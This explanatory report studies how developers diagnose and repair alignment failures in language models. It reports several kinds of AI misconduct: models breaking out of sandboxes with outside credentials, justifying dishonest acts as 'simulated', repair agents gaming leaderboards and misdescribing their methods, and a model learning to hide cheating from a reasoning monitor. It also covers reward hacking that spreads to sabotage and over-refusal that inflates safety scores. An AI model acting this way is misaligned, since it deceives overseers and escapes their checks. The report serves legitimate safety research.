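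In about 0.025% of its attempts, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which they were. Most of these attempts were at broken computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may bias its models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure.

The best evidence for a particular repair concerns *alignment environments*, practice tasks that teach a model where to stop. In one kind, Anthropic takes an ordinary task, makes it impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewards the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this sort and another without them. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Alignment tests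 showed only a small difference, so Anthropic released the version without them. It is now reasonably confident that this was a mistake.

To test the repair, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training, where the average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2. The training that produced the released model lowered the score to about 4.1, while training instead with a larger and more varied set of alignment environments lowered it to about 2.8. Because both versions started from the same checkpoint, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between separate models. It still doesn't prove that the missing environments caused the incident, since adding them could reduce biased reasoning that had another cause. The scores also come from simulations, and the model's behaviour on the real internet might improve less.

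Flawed training environments remain another possible cause. The version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on them also went through a simplified simulation of an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. This result doesn't establish how much such environments contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour.

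Newer models have improved further. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, so it may behave less well when it doesn't suspect a test. The figures also can't show which of Anthropic's many changes caused the improvement.

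The diagnosis still lacks outside confirmation. Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation that was to last at least eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. It published two other assessments of Anthropic that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's August report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, and was separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

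### Tracing a failure to training examples

Anthropic compared whole models and whole sets of environments. *Data attribution* works at a finer scale, estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. This is difficult in large models because the effect of one example is spread thinly over a vast number of weights, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a failure in OLMo 2, an open model that would comply with a dangerous request if the user added harmless formatting instructions. Its developers had trained it on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. For each pair, the researchers calculated the difference between the two answers in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. They then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference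 matched the change in activations that went with the bad behaviour. Retraining the model without the highest-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and retraining it with the labels on those pairs swapped reduced it by 78%.

A result like this leads almost directly to a recommendation to remove or relabel these examples and train again. Retraining also tests the diagnosis, because removing unrelated examples should change the behaviour little. But at least a fifth of the behaviour remained after retraining, so the method had either missed some of the responsible examples or found only one of several causes.

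A search that needs less computation may sometimes be enough. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. They scored the examples by their estimated influence, filtered the data by score and retrained. The misalignment became substantially stronger or weaker depending on which examples they removed. Rating how harmful each example looked, which required no access to the model's internals, could also identify examples that affected the misalignment. The influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them, so a developer should recalculate them before applying them to a different model.

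Both studies worked with fixed sets of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, which change as its weights change. An attempt that led to a bad habit may depend on hundreds of earlier ones. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) deals with the limits of attribution in this setting, where Anthropic was also looking for its root cause.

### Tracing a failure to internal features

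A developer can also look for the part of the model's internal activity that produces the behaviour. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller model that breaks activations down into *features*, patterns that people can often interpret, such as one active in angry text. In earlier work, OpenAI used one to find a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o. That approach compared a model before and after harmful training, but the features that changed most were not always the ones that caused the behaviour.

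Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, needed only the misbehaving model. They collected prompts to which it sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, then estimated how much each feature had contributed to each answer. The exact way to do this is to replace a feature's activity with its average value and see how much less likely the answer becomes. With about two million features, that would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

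*contribution* ≈ −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *a* is the model's activation at a given word of the prompt, *ā* is its average over many prompts, and *d* is the feature's direction in the activations. The gradient *g* measures how a small change in the activation would affect the model's *loss*, which is lower when the answer is more likely. The contribution is large when the feature was unusually active and this made the answer more likely.

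Suppose the feature is 3 units more active than usual and *g* · *d* is −0.2 for the bad answer. The feature's contribution to that answer is then 0.6. If *g* · *d* is 0.1 for the good answer to the same prompt, the contribution to the good answer is −0.3. The difference of 0.9 means the feature contributed more to the bad answer than to the good one. The researchers averaged such differences over many pairs of answers and kept the 100 highest-scoring features.

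In a separate test, they turned individual features up or down and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. One model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, much like the broadband assistant. From 148 pairs of answers, they found many features that made this more or less common. The top feature was the same in another model, which had learned to give inaccurate health information and then misbehaved more widely. This feature was more active in heated political writing, and turning it up produced aggressive, extreme text. It increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

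A developer that finds the shared feature behind one failure has a reason to test for the other. But suppressing the feature could also affect legitimate uses, such as summarising a heated speech. The formula is only an approximation, and a poor one where the gradient changes sharply. The method also doesn't identify the training examples that gave the feature its influence. If the broadband company rents its model, it couldn't use this method, because reading the activations requires access to the model's internals.

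### A comparison with cloud outages

Engineers who run cloud services have been testing machine-written proposals since at least 2023, when Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues published a study of language models that recommend causes and mitigations for outages. A newer test, *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), contains 950 past incidents from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. A language model has to predict the cause and mitigation of each incident from its title and a summary, after the researchers have removed sentences that give away the answer. The records contain a cause for 911 of the incidents, a mitigation for 832 and a longer-term preventive measure for 555. The distinction between mitigation and prevention resembles the one between containment and repair.

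Researchers have no comparable record of known causes for alignment failures. Engineers could usually name the cause of an outage afterwards, so a researcher can check a model's proposal against it. Anthropic studied its incidents for weeks and still couldn't name one root cause. A system that diagnoses alignment failures will often have to be judged by whether its corrections work, which takes longer and depends on the quality of the tests. Success is also harder to confirm than with an outage, which has usually clearly ended, because a model's disposition can survive a correction and reappear in circumstances that nobody tested.

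### What a usable recommendation contains

Since the diagnosis is often uncertain, the approver needs to know how uncertain it is and what would prove it wrong. In the case of the broadband assistant, with invented figures, a recommendation could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 50 confirmed cases, replayed ten times each. The assistant confirmed the wrong date in 80% of replays, in 40% without the prompt line about contradicting customers, and in 2% when the customer asked a neutral question |
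| Suspected cause | The prompt line causes about half of the errors (95% likely). A tendency in the weights to agree with users causes most of the rest (75% likely) |
| Rival explanations for the rest | The software doesn't always fetch the record when a customer states a date (15%); something else (10%). The logs can settle whether the record was there |
| Action | Delete the line, add an instruction to check the record before confirming a date, and withhold the cancellation tool. Send the cases to the model's developer |
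| Expected side effects | The assistant may wrongly contradict customers whose records are out of date. Customers must phone to cancel |
| How to undo it | Restore the saved prompt and the tool, which takes minutes. Customers who have already paid a fee need refunds separately |
| Result that would show failure | On 200 new chats, the assistant still confirms a wrong date in more than 5%, or contradicts more than 2% of the customers who are right |

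The probabilities help the approver judge each part of the action separately. Deleting a line from the prompt is easy to reverse, so 95% is more than enough. A 75% chance that the weights are at fault may not justify retraining the model, particularly when checking the logs could rule out the main rival explanation in an afternoon. The probabilities are useful only if they are roughly right. The company can test this over time by checking whether about three in four of the causes that the system rates at 75% turn out to be correct.

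Before anyone makes the change, the system should also state what result would count as failure. Otherwise, people may be tempted to describe a disappointing result of 8% as progress from 80%.

The list of rival explanations might have helped Anthropic in July, when it accepted that the models believed their targets were simulated. An obvious rival was that the models could recognise a real system but tended to explain the evidence away. Showing the same evidence to a fresh copy of the model, one of the tests Anthropic's researchers later ran, would have been a quick way to compare the two explanations.

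## How well do AI agents repair other models?

A recommendation to train a model further leaves most of the work undone. Someone has to produce the training examples, decide how hard to train on them, and check that the new model behaves better without losing anything important. In 2026, two groups of researchers connected with Anthropic gave this work to AI agents. The agents nearly always raised the scores they were trying to improve, and the gains usually carried over to other tests, though they were sometimes much smaller there. The checks for side effects were too coarse to rule out substantial damage.

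### From one bad answer to a retrained model

Zhang and colleagues' agent, A3, starts from a single question and the model's bad answer to it. A language model describes what went wrong and forms a *hypothesis*, a category of questions that should provoke the same failure. For the broadband assistant, the first hypothesis might be that it gives in when a customer states a wrong contract date. A3 then forms new hypotheses by changing one or two features of an old one, such as the topic or the structure of the conversation. It might replace the date with a price, or have the customer object after the assistant has answered correctly.

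For each hypothesis, a tool called Bloom writes 20 questions designed to trigger the failure. A3 then makes a harmless counterpart to each question by replacing the part that makes it harmful. The counterparts help detect a model that does well on the first set only by contradicting every customer or refusing every awkward request. A3 tests the model on both sets and uses the results when it proposes the next hypotheses. In the experiments, A3 ran ten rounds of about five or six hypotheses each, for a total of at least 1,000 questions of each kind.

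A3 uses 70% of this material for training, 20% for comparing its attempts, and the last 10%, the unfamiliar categories described earlier, for the final measurement.

Training on a narrow set of examples can make a model lose unrelated skills, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. To guard against this, A3 leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a *low-rank adapter*, a much smaller set of extra weights. It also mixes ordinary questions into the training data, with the answers the model gave before the repair. After each training run, the agent reads the results of all earlier runs and adjusts the settings, including the size of the training steps, the share of ordinary questions and the weight given to each category. The agent made 30 attempts for each failure.

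The researchers required the model to fail on fewer than 5% of the harmful questions and lose no more than 1% on tests of general capability. Within those limits, A3 had to keep overcautious answers to harmless questions as rare as possible.

The 5.3% failure rate on unfamiliar sycophancy questions therefore just missed the target. A3 did less well on an outside test of sycophancy, where the failure rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. On an outside test of political neutrality, the model's score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. The outside sycophancy test may define failure more strictly, but the gap between 5.3% and 42.0% is probably also due to A3's unfamiliar questions coming from the same question-writing process as its training questions. An approver who sees only a repair agent's own test results should expect a smaller improvement in real use.

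The capability results are encouraging but can't confirm the 1% limit. After the sycophancy repair, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, fell from 52.9% to 52.4%. Its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 31.5% to 33.5%. Each figure has a margin of error of more than 2 points, so a loss of 2% could easily go unnoticed.

A3 does seem to benefit from adjusting to its results. For comparison, the researchers generated ten times as many questions as they needed, kept the tenth that provoked the worst answers, and trained the model on corrected versions. Against jailbreaks that combine several simple tricks, this left a failure rate of 12.7% on unfamiliar questions and 19% on more familiar ones. Training on an existing public dataset meant to reduce sycophancy made the model more sycophantic.

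The agent had much more trouble with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, which easily lost other skills. Settings that had worked for the first model cut its MMLU-Pro score from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary questions, leaving only 15% for the repair. The sycophancy rate fell by little more than 2 percentage points, and the rate of overcautious answers by about 6. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers mix repair examples into the main post-training instead of training a finished model on them. This may be good advice for future models, but it is a slow way to fix one already in use.

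### A forerunner with a single score

A month later, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked on a research problem instead of a particular failure. In *weak-to-strong supervision*, a weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

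*gap recovered* = (*strong model taught by the weak one* − *weak model*) / (*strong model taught with correct labels* − *weak model*)

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for judging which of two chat answers was better, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, shared their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. The run cost about $18,000.

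The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and saw a score each time, so part of the 0.97 may be luck or a close fit to that test. Anthropic therefore tried the agents' two best methods on new subjects. One scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, still about double what people had managed. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concludes that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they had worked with. It also argues that the hard part of such research is shifting from thinking of ideas to designing tests that agents can't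 pass in unintended ways.

### Ten failures, five agents each

Two members of that team later studied repair directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten alignment failures to fix, one at a time, in small open models. They first published the work in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. In the later abstract, they also claim only that the repairs "largely" preserve general capability.

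In each run, four agents first search the research literature and write a shared survey of methods. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then work on the failure in parallel. Each copy receives a briefing that defines the failure, lists the tests and gives the faulty model's current score on each test, but contains no test questions.

Each agent chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before any training, so it can't adjust the reasoning to fit the result. Another copy of Claude reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or has a stronger model write the training examples. If stronger models could write the examples, an agent could train the small model to copy Claude's answers. That method would be of little use for repairing the most capable models, which have no stronger model to copy.

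If the method passes, the agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scores the result and posts it on a leaderboard that all five agents can see. The agent then starts a new session with notes on its earlier attempts. The run stops after 48 hours, or sooner if the scores stop rising. In most runs, the agents tried 150 to 220 methods.

The agents' best repair for deception targeted answers that change under pressure. Gemma-2-2B can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but may say Sydney if the user offers a tip or supplies a text containing that mistake. The agent asked each question neutrally, recorded the model's answer, and trained the model to give the same answer under pressure. This alone might teach the model to ignore whatever the user adds, including reasonable requests, so the agent also wrote pairs of examples that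 were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. The whole training set had between 2,000 and 2,600 examples.

Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the distance to a perfect score a repair covers:

*share of gap closed* = (*new score* − *old score*) / (1 − *old score*)

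One of the hallucination tests, for example, checks whether a model's answers stick to a given document. The model scored 0.577 before any repair. A repair that raised this to 0.788 would close 0.211 of a gap of 0.423, or about half. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the *geometric mean* of the fractions closed, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. If a repair closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is only 40%. If it makes no progress on one test, its score is zero, however well it does on the others.

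The figures below come from the August version.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model | Gap closed by the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
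| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unneeded advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
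| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

For each failure, the researchers picked whichever of five models had the most room to improve, so the percentages don't show which failures are hardest in general.

Sycophancy, the broadband company's problem, came last. The best repair closed about 68% of the gap on a test of whether the model flatters users when giving feedback, and 33% on a test of whether it sides with the user in personal disputes. The geometric mean across the three tests was 26%, so the repair must have closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third, which covers factual answers, the kind the broadband assistant gets wrong.

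The choice of training method mattered more for sycophancy than the choice of examples. When the agents could only train the model to imitate good answers, they closed no more than 6% of the gap, whether they used public data or wrote their own. When they could also train the model to match the word probabilities of an unmodified copy of itself, they closed 18.7%. The 26% repair used the same method but first altered the copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic. These were single runs, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the results suggest that a repair system limited to writing training examples, as A3 largely is, may miss the better repairs.

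The agents sometimes broke the rules. A monitor that read their work afterwards flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these were attempts to get a higher score by luck without improving the model, and the rest involved forbidden training data or misleading descriptions. None of the flagged methods were included in the reported results. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic acknowledges that future models might reveal their intentions there less often.

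### Do the repairs carry over?

For every failure, the researchers held out one test from the agents that measured the same kind of misbehaviour in different material. For example, the agents worked on prompt injection using instructions hidden in text, while the held-out test gave the model tools to use. The operating system blocked the agents from reading the held-out data. For all ten failures, the top repair on the leaderboard scored better than the untrained model on the held-out test.

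Some hidden tests were closer to the visible ones than others. The power-seeking test used new games from a collection the agents had already worked on, and the privacy test used a different section of a familiar test. Success on these two is weaker evidence than success on the tool test.

The researchers also ran the repairs through Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents situations that might provoke the misbehaviour and scores the conversation. They used the hidden test to choose these repairs from the top of the leaderboard, and didn't use Petri for any selection. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The same training methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

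Much of this success depends on using several tests at once. In a separate run, five agents tried to fix prompt injection using only one test. They closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but only 2.0% on a second, and the model became worse on a third. In larger experiments with jailbreaks, three teams each improved the score on their own test, but on average the gains hardly carried over to the other tests. A company that has an agent work only on its own 200 questions about contract dates could therefore end up with an assistant that handles contract dates well but still gives in about prices.

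Good scores can be misleading even when they come from several tests. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited repairs with different leaderboard rankings. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is better.

| Repair | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Around the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
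| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement is between the bottom and middle repairs on the leaderboard. The top repair for deception did no better than the middle one, and the bottom one left the model more deceptive than before, although its score on the agents' tests had risen slightly. Four repairs for each of two failures are too few to show whether the benefit levels off. The researchers note that it might keep growing too slowly for this experiment to detect, or that such small models might not be able to improve further. But an approver has little reason to prefer the top repair if a middle one does less damage elsewhere.

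### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose repairs. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They were allowed up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the failures. Chen's team then carried out each idea and scored it on the same tests as the agents' methods.

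The agents' best repair beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking the lead after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the conditions heavily favored the agents, who had about 150 attempts and could learn from each one, while the people had to describe a method without trying it and never saw a score. Taking the best of so many noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. Scoring by geometric mean put the human participants at a further disadvantage, because an idea that made no improvement on just one test scored zero overall, and its author had no chance to fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

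For these reasons, the researchers do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising repairs, and people refine what the agents find.

Averages overstate the agents' advantage over humans. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human ideas closed 20% on average. But it also reports that the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed well over half of the gap. It was based on the same idea as the agents' repair, which was to train the model to stand by its own honest answers.

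The researchers also ran the agents 30 times with a human idea as a starting point and 30 times without one, and the results were about the same. In the April experiment, by contrast, giving each agent a different vague direction helped a great deal. When the researchers gave five agents five different human ideas for stopping jailbreaks, the agents settled on similar methods within about 20 attempts.

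Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 plus the price of the graphics processors, while one person's eight-hour attempt cost $1,200. Even if an experienced researcher with a computer and two days would find a better repair, a company with dozens of failures to fix may not be able to hire enough such researchers. It is unclear, however, whether people could properly review so many machine-made repairs.

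### What the capability check lets through

Anthropic's summary says that the agents found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". The data don't support so strong a claim.

The check used 300 questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a required format. A score on so few questions is uncertain. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% interval around its score extends in each direction by roughly

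1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If the original model scores 60% on 200 questions, its interval extends about 7 points in each direction, from 53% to 67%. The check rejected a repair only if the repaired model's whole interval lay below the original's. A repaired model that scores 47% has an interval of about 40% to 54%, which overlaps with the original's, so the repair passes. The check can therefore allow a drop of up to about 13 points. With 2,000 questions, each interval would extend only about 2 points in each direction, and the largest drop that could pass would be about 4 points.

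| Questions | Interval at a score of 60% | Largest drop that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 53% to 67% | About 13 points |
| 300 | 54% to 66% | About 11 points |
| 2,000 | 58% to 62% | About 4 points |

Overlapping intervals are also a lenient standard. A statistical test of the difference between two scores near 60%, each based on 200 questions, would treat a drop of about 10 points as significant. Comparing the models question by question would often detect smaller drops, since both answered the same questions.

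Instruction-following fell after all ten repairs, and by 9.5 to 12 points after those for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. Any one of these drops might be chance, but if the repairs had no effect on instruction-following and the results were independent, the probability of ten drops would be about 1 in 1,024. The true probability is higher because the results share the same questions and some share an original model, but a real loss is still a more plausible explanation than chance.

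Mathematics performance held up better, except that the highest-scoring repair, the one for reward hacking, lowered the model's GSM8K score by 10 points. MMLU scores stayed level or rose in eight out of ten cases.

Chen and colleagues report these losses and say that their check can rule out a collapse in capability but can't certify that capability is unchanged. The broadband company's assistant relies on its system prompt for instructions on when to check a record and when to hand over to a person. If a repair makes it ignore one more instruction in ten, customers may be worse off than they were with the sycophancy. A small check makes sense during the search, because the evaluator has to run it for every method. The developer could then test the few best repairs on thousands of questions before choosing one.

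### Larger models

The five models in the main experiment had at most 7 billion weights, far fewer than the models people use most. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had received some initial training on good conduct, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't invent new training methods, and it had to reduce all ten failures at once, as measured by Petri. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

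Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison is hard to accept, because Sonnet 5 worked directly towards the audit that supplied the final score and needed to improve only what it measured. Anthropic's own training also had to prepare the model for situations the audit doesn't cover. The researchers say that the result doesn't apply to alignment overall. They also didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would normally do a lot of after an early checkpoint. Still, the result is better than that of the April experiment, where the agents' method made no measurable difference to a production model.

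In two further runs, twelve agents spent a week on each of two open models, one with 32 billion weights and the other with 72 billion, again working on ten kinds of harm at once. The average score on Petri's scale fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one. Reducing one kind of harm rarely made another much worse.

The repairs conflicted mainly with helpfulness. A model that refuses more requests looks safer on most tests, so the researchers rejected any repair that made the model refuse harmless requests measurably more often. For the 32-billion-weight model, this rule accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. Without the rule, the agents would have delivered the highest-scoring repair, which scored 48 overall but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best repair that passed scored 22, and it passed only narrowly. A3 uses harmless counterpart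 questions to guard against the same excessive refusals.

In all these experiments, the agents had a score to improve and could find out within about an hour whether a repair had helped. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a test, and that others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. The Claude break-ins had both problems, and an automated repair agent could not have started until Anthropic had built its simulated exercise.

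### Rewriting the answer instead

A company that can't retrain its model could correct each bad answer before the user sees it. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that does this without changing the model, which this report calls containment. The system scores an answer from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, fairness, reliability and transparency. If the overall score is below 7, it explains what was wrong and has a language model rewrite the answer, up to three times.

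The researchers collected 4,276 answers from four commercial models, and 426 of them scored below 7. They compared three ways of dealing with those 426. The simplest was to discard the answer and ask again without any explanation. In the second, a separate model used the explanation to rewrite the answer. In the third, the original model received the explanation and revised its own answer.

| Approach | Answers that reached the pass mark | Same, on the five qualities that respond to rewriting | Usefulness out of 5 |
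|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Rewrite by a separate model | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |
| Revision by the original model | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |

The separate model fixed almost all the failing answers, but their average usefulness fell by 22.3% from 4.70. Revision by the original model avoided that loss but fixed far fewer answers. Of the 169 answers it failed to bring up to the pass mark, it made 21 worse.

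The 96.9% figure warrants caution. The researchers work for Responsible AI Labs, which makes RAIL Guard, and they scored it with the company's own measure. The instructions for the separate model required it to satisfy the same eight qualities that the measure scores, which gave it the grading criteria in advance. An AI judge, not human readers, rated the answers' usefulness, and no one has yet checked the company's scores against human experts' judgement.

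The measure also looks odd in places. More than 90% of all answers failed on transparency and on accountability, and 82.5% failed on inclusivity. Verma and colleagues conclude that current models have structural defects that rewriting can't fix, but it is at least as likely that the measure requires things many good answers don't need. For example, answers score higher for citing sources and acknowledging limitations, and answers consisting of computer code did worst. A rewriter that adds such material to a short, correct answer would raise the answer's score but make it less useful, which is what the results show.

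RAIL Guard can also check an agent's actions before they run. Across 1,600 simulated tasks, letting the system block an action and have the agent revise its plan reduced the share of tasks with an unsafe action from 10.6% to 7.1%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. This may be more useful to the broadband company than rewriting, because it could stop a mistaken cancellation while the developer looks for a repair. But it would have to stop the mistake every time, because the assistant would still be just as likely to agree with the next customer.

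## Why can a repaired model pass its tests and still be misaligned?

A test covers a limited set of situations, and a developer uses the result to predict how the model will behave in all the others. This prediction can be wrong even when everyone is honest. The developer may have chosen a repair that scored well by luck. Training may have taught the model to evade the detector without behaving better. Or the repair may work only in situations that resemble the training data, as test questions often do. The prediction is least reliable for a model that can tell a test from real use, because it may behave well only during tests.

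### The best of many attempts

Suppose an agent produces 150 equally good repairs for the broadband assistant, and each repair's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest score will be about 8 points (2.65 standard deviations) above the true value. If every repair really succeeds 60% of the time, the top-scoring one will appear to succeed about 68% of the time, but it should fall back to about 60% on a fresh set of questions.

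An error of that size is realistic. The tests that Chen and colleagues gave their agents averaged around 200 examples each, and a score of 60% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Some of this error is the same for every repair, because each is tested on the same questions. Only the part that differs between repairs inflates the winner's score.

In practice some repairs are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality varies between repairs with standard deviation *τ* and the scores have random error *σ*, the expected real lead is

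*real lead* = *apparent lead* × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

Suppose a developer tests 150 repairs whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the test's random error also has a standard deviation of 3 points. The repair with the highest measured score will appear to be about 11 points above the average but will really be about 5.6 points above it. The developer is right to pick that repair but should expect its true score to be lower than its measured score.

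Some of Chen's agents tried to exploit this noise by resubmitting the same model, hoping for a higher score. The monitor caught 26 such attempts, only one of which reached the top three on its leaderboard.

Testing a repaired model on more questions, or on new ones, corrects for luck but not for a weakness in the type of test. In the experiments where each team of agents worked on a single jailbreak test, excessive refusal again raised the score. On one test, the repairs that Chen's team rejected for refusing too many harmless requests had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the repairs it accepted. On another, the figures were 95% and 43%. One model with a high score complied with only 6% of harmless requests, a problem that more jailbreak questions would not have revealed.

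### Training against a detector

A developer with a good monitor may want to use it in training by penalising the model whenever the monitor flags something. Training then reinforces anything that reduces flags, whether the model misbehaves less or hides its misbehaviour better.

In a hypothetical example, a model earns 1 point for passing a coding task and loses 1 point if a monitor catches it cheating. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning.

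| What the model does | Passes | Caught | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 90% | 20% | 0.7 |

Training will favour the third row. If the model used to cheat openly, the share of flagged attempts falls from 90% to 20%, which looks like a great improvement even though the model cheats as much as before. If the monitor caught more than half of the concealed cheating, honest work would earn the most. Training against a detector can therefore be safe, but only if the detector also catches the concealed version of the behaviour, and the developer may not know whether it does.

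Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported this kind of evasion in 2025. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks while another model monitored its written reasoning, where it often said it was going to cheat. When they penalised the model for such reasoning, it eventually learned to stop saying so but continued to cheat. In 2026, Anthropic modified the monitor for its higher-risk training environments with the same risk in mind.

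Choosing between finished repairs by their number of flags puts much less optimization pressure on the detector than training against it does. A single choice among 150 repairs can convey only about 7 bits of information from the detector (log₂ 150 ≈ 7.2), while training conveys a little more with every attempt. A repair agent that reads the flags after each attempt and rewrites its training data accordingly is somewhere in between.

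### Repairs that hold only in some situations

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model ways to cheat in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, then trained it in those environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. The researchers then tried to repair it with safety training on chat-like prompts. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. A developer who ran only chat tests would have concluded that the repair had fully worked.

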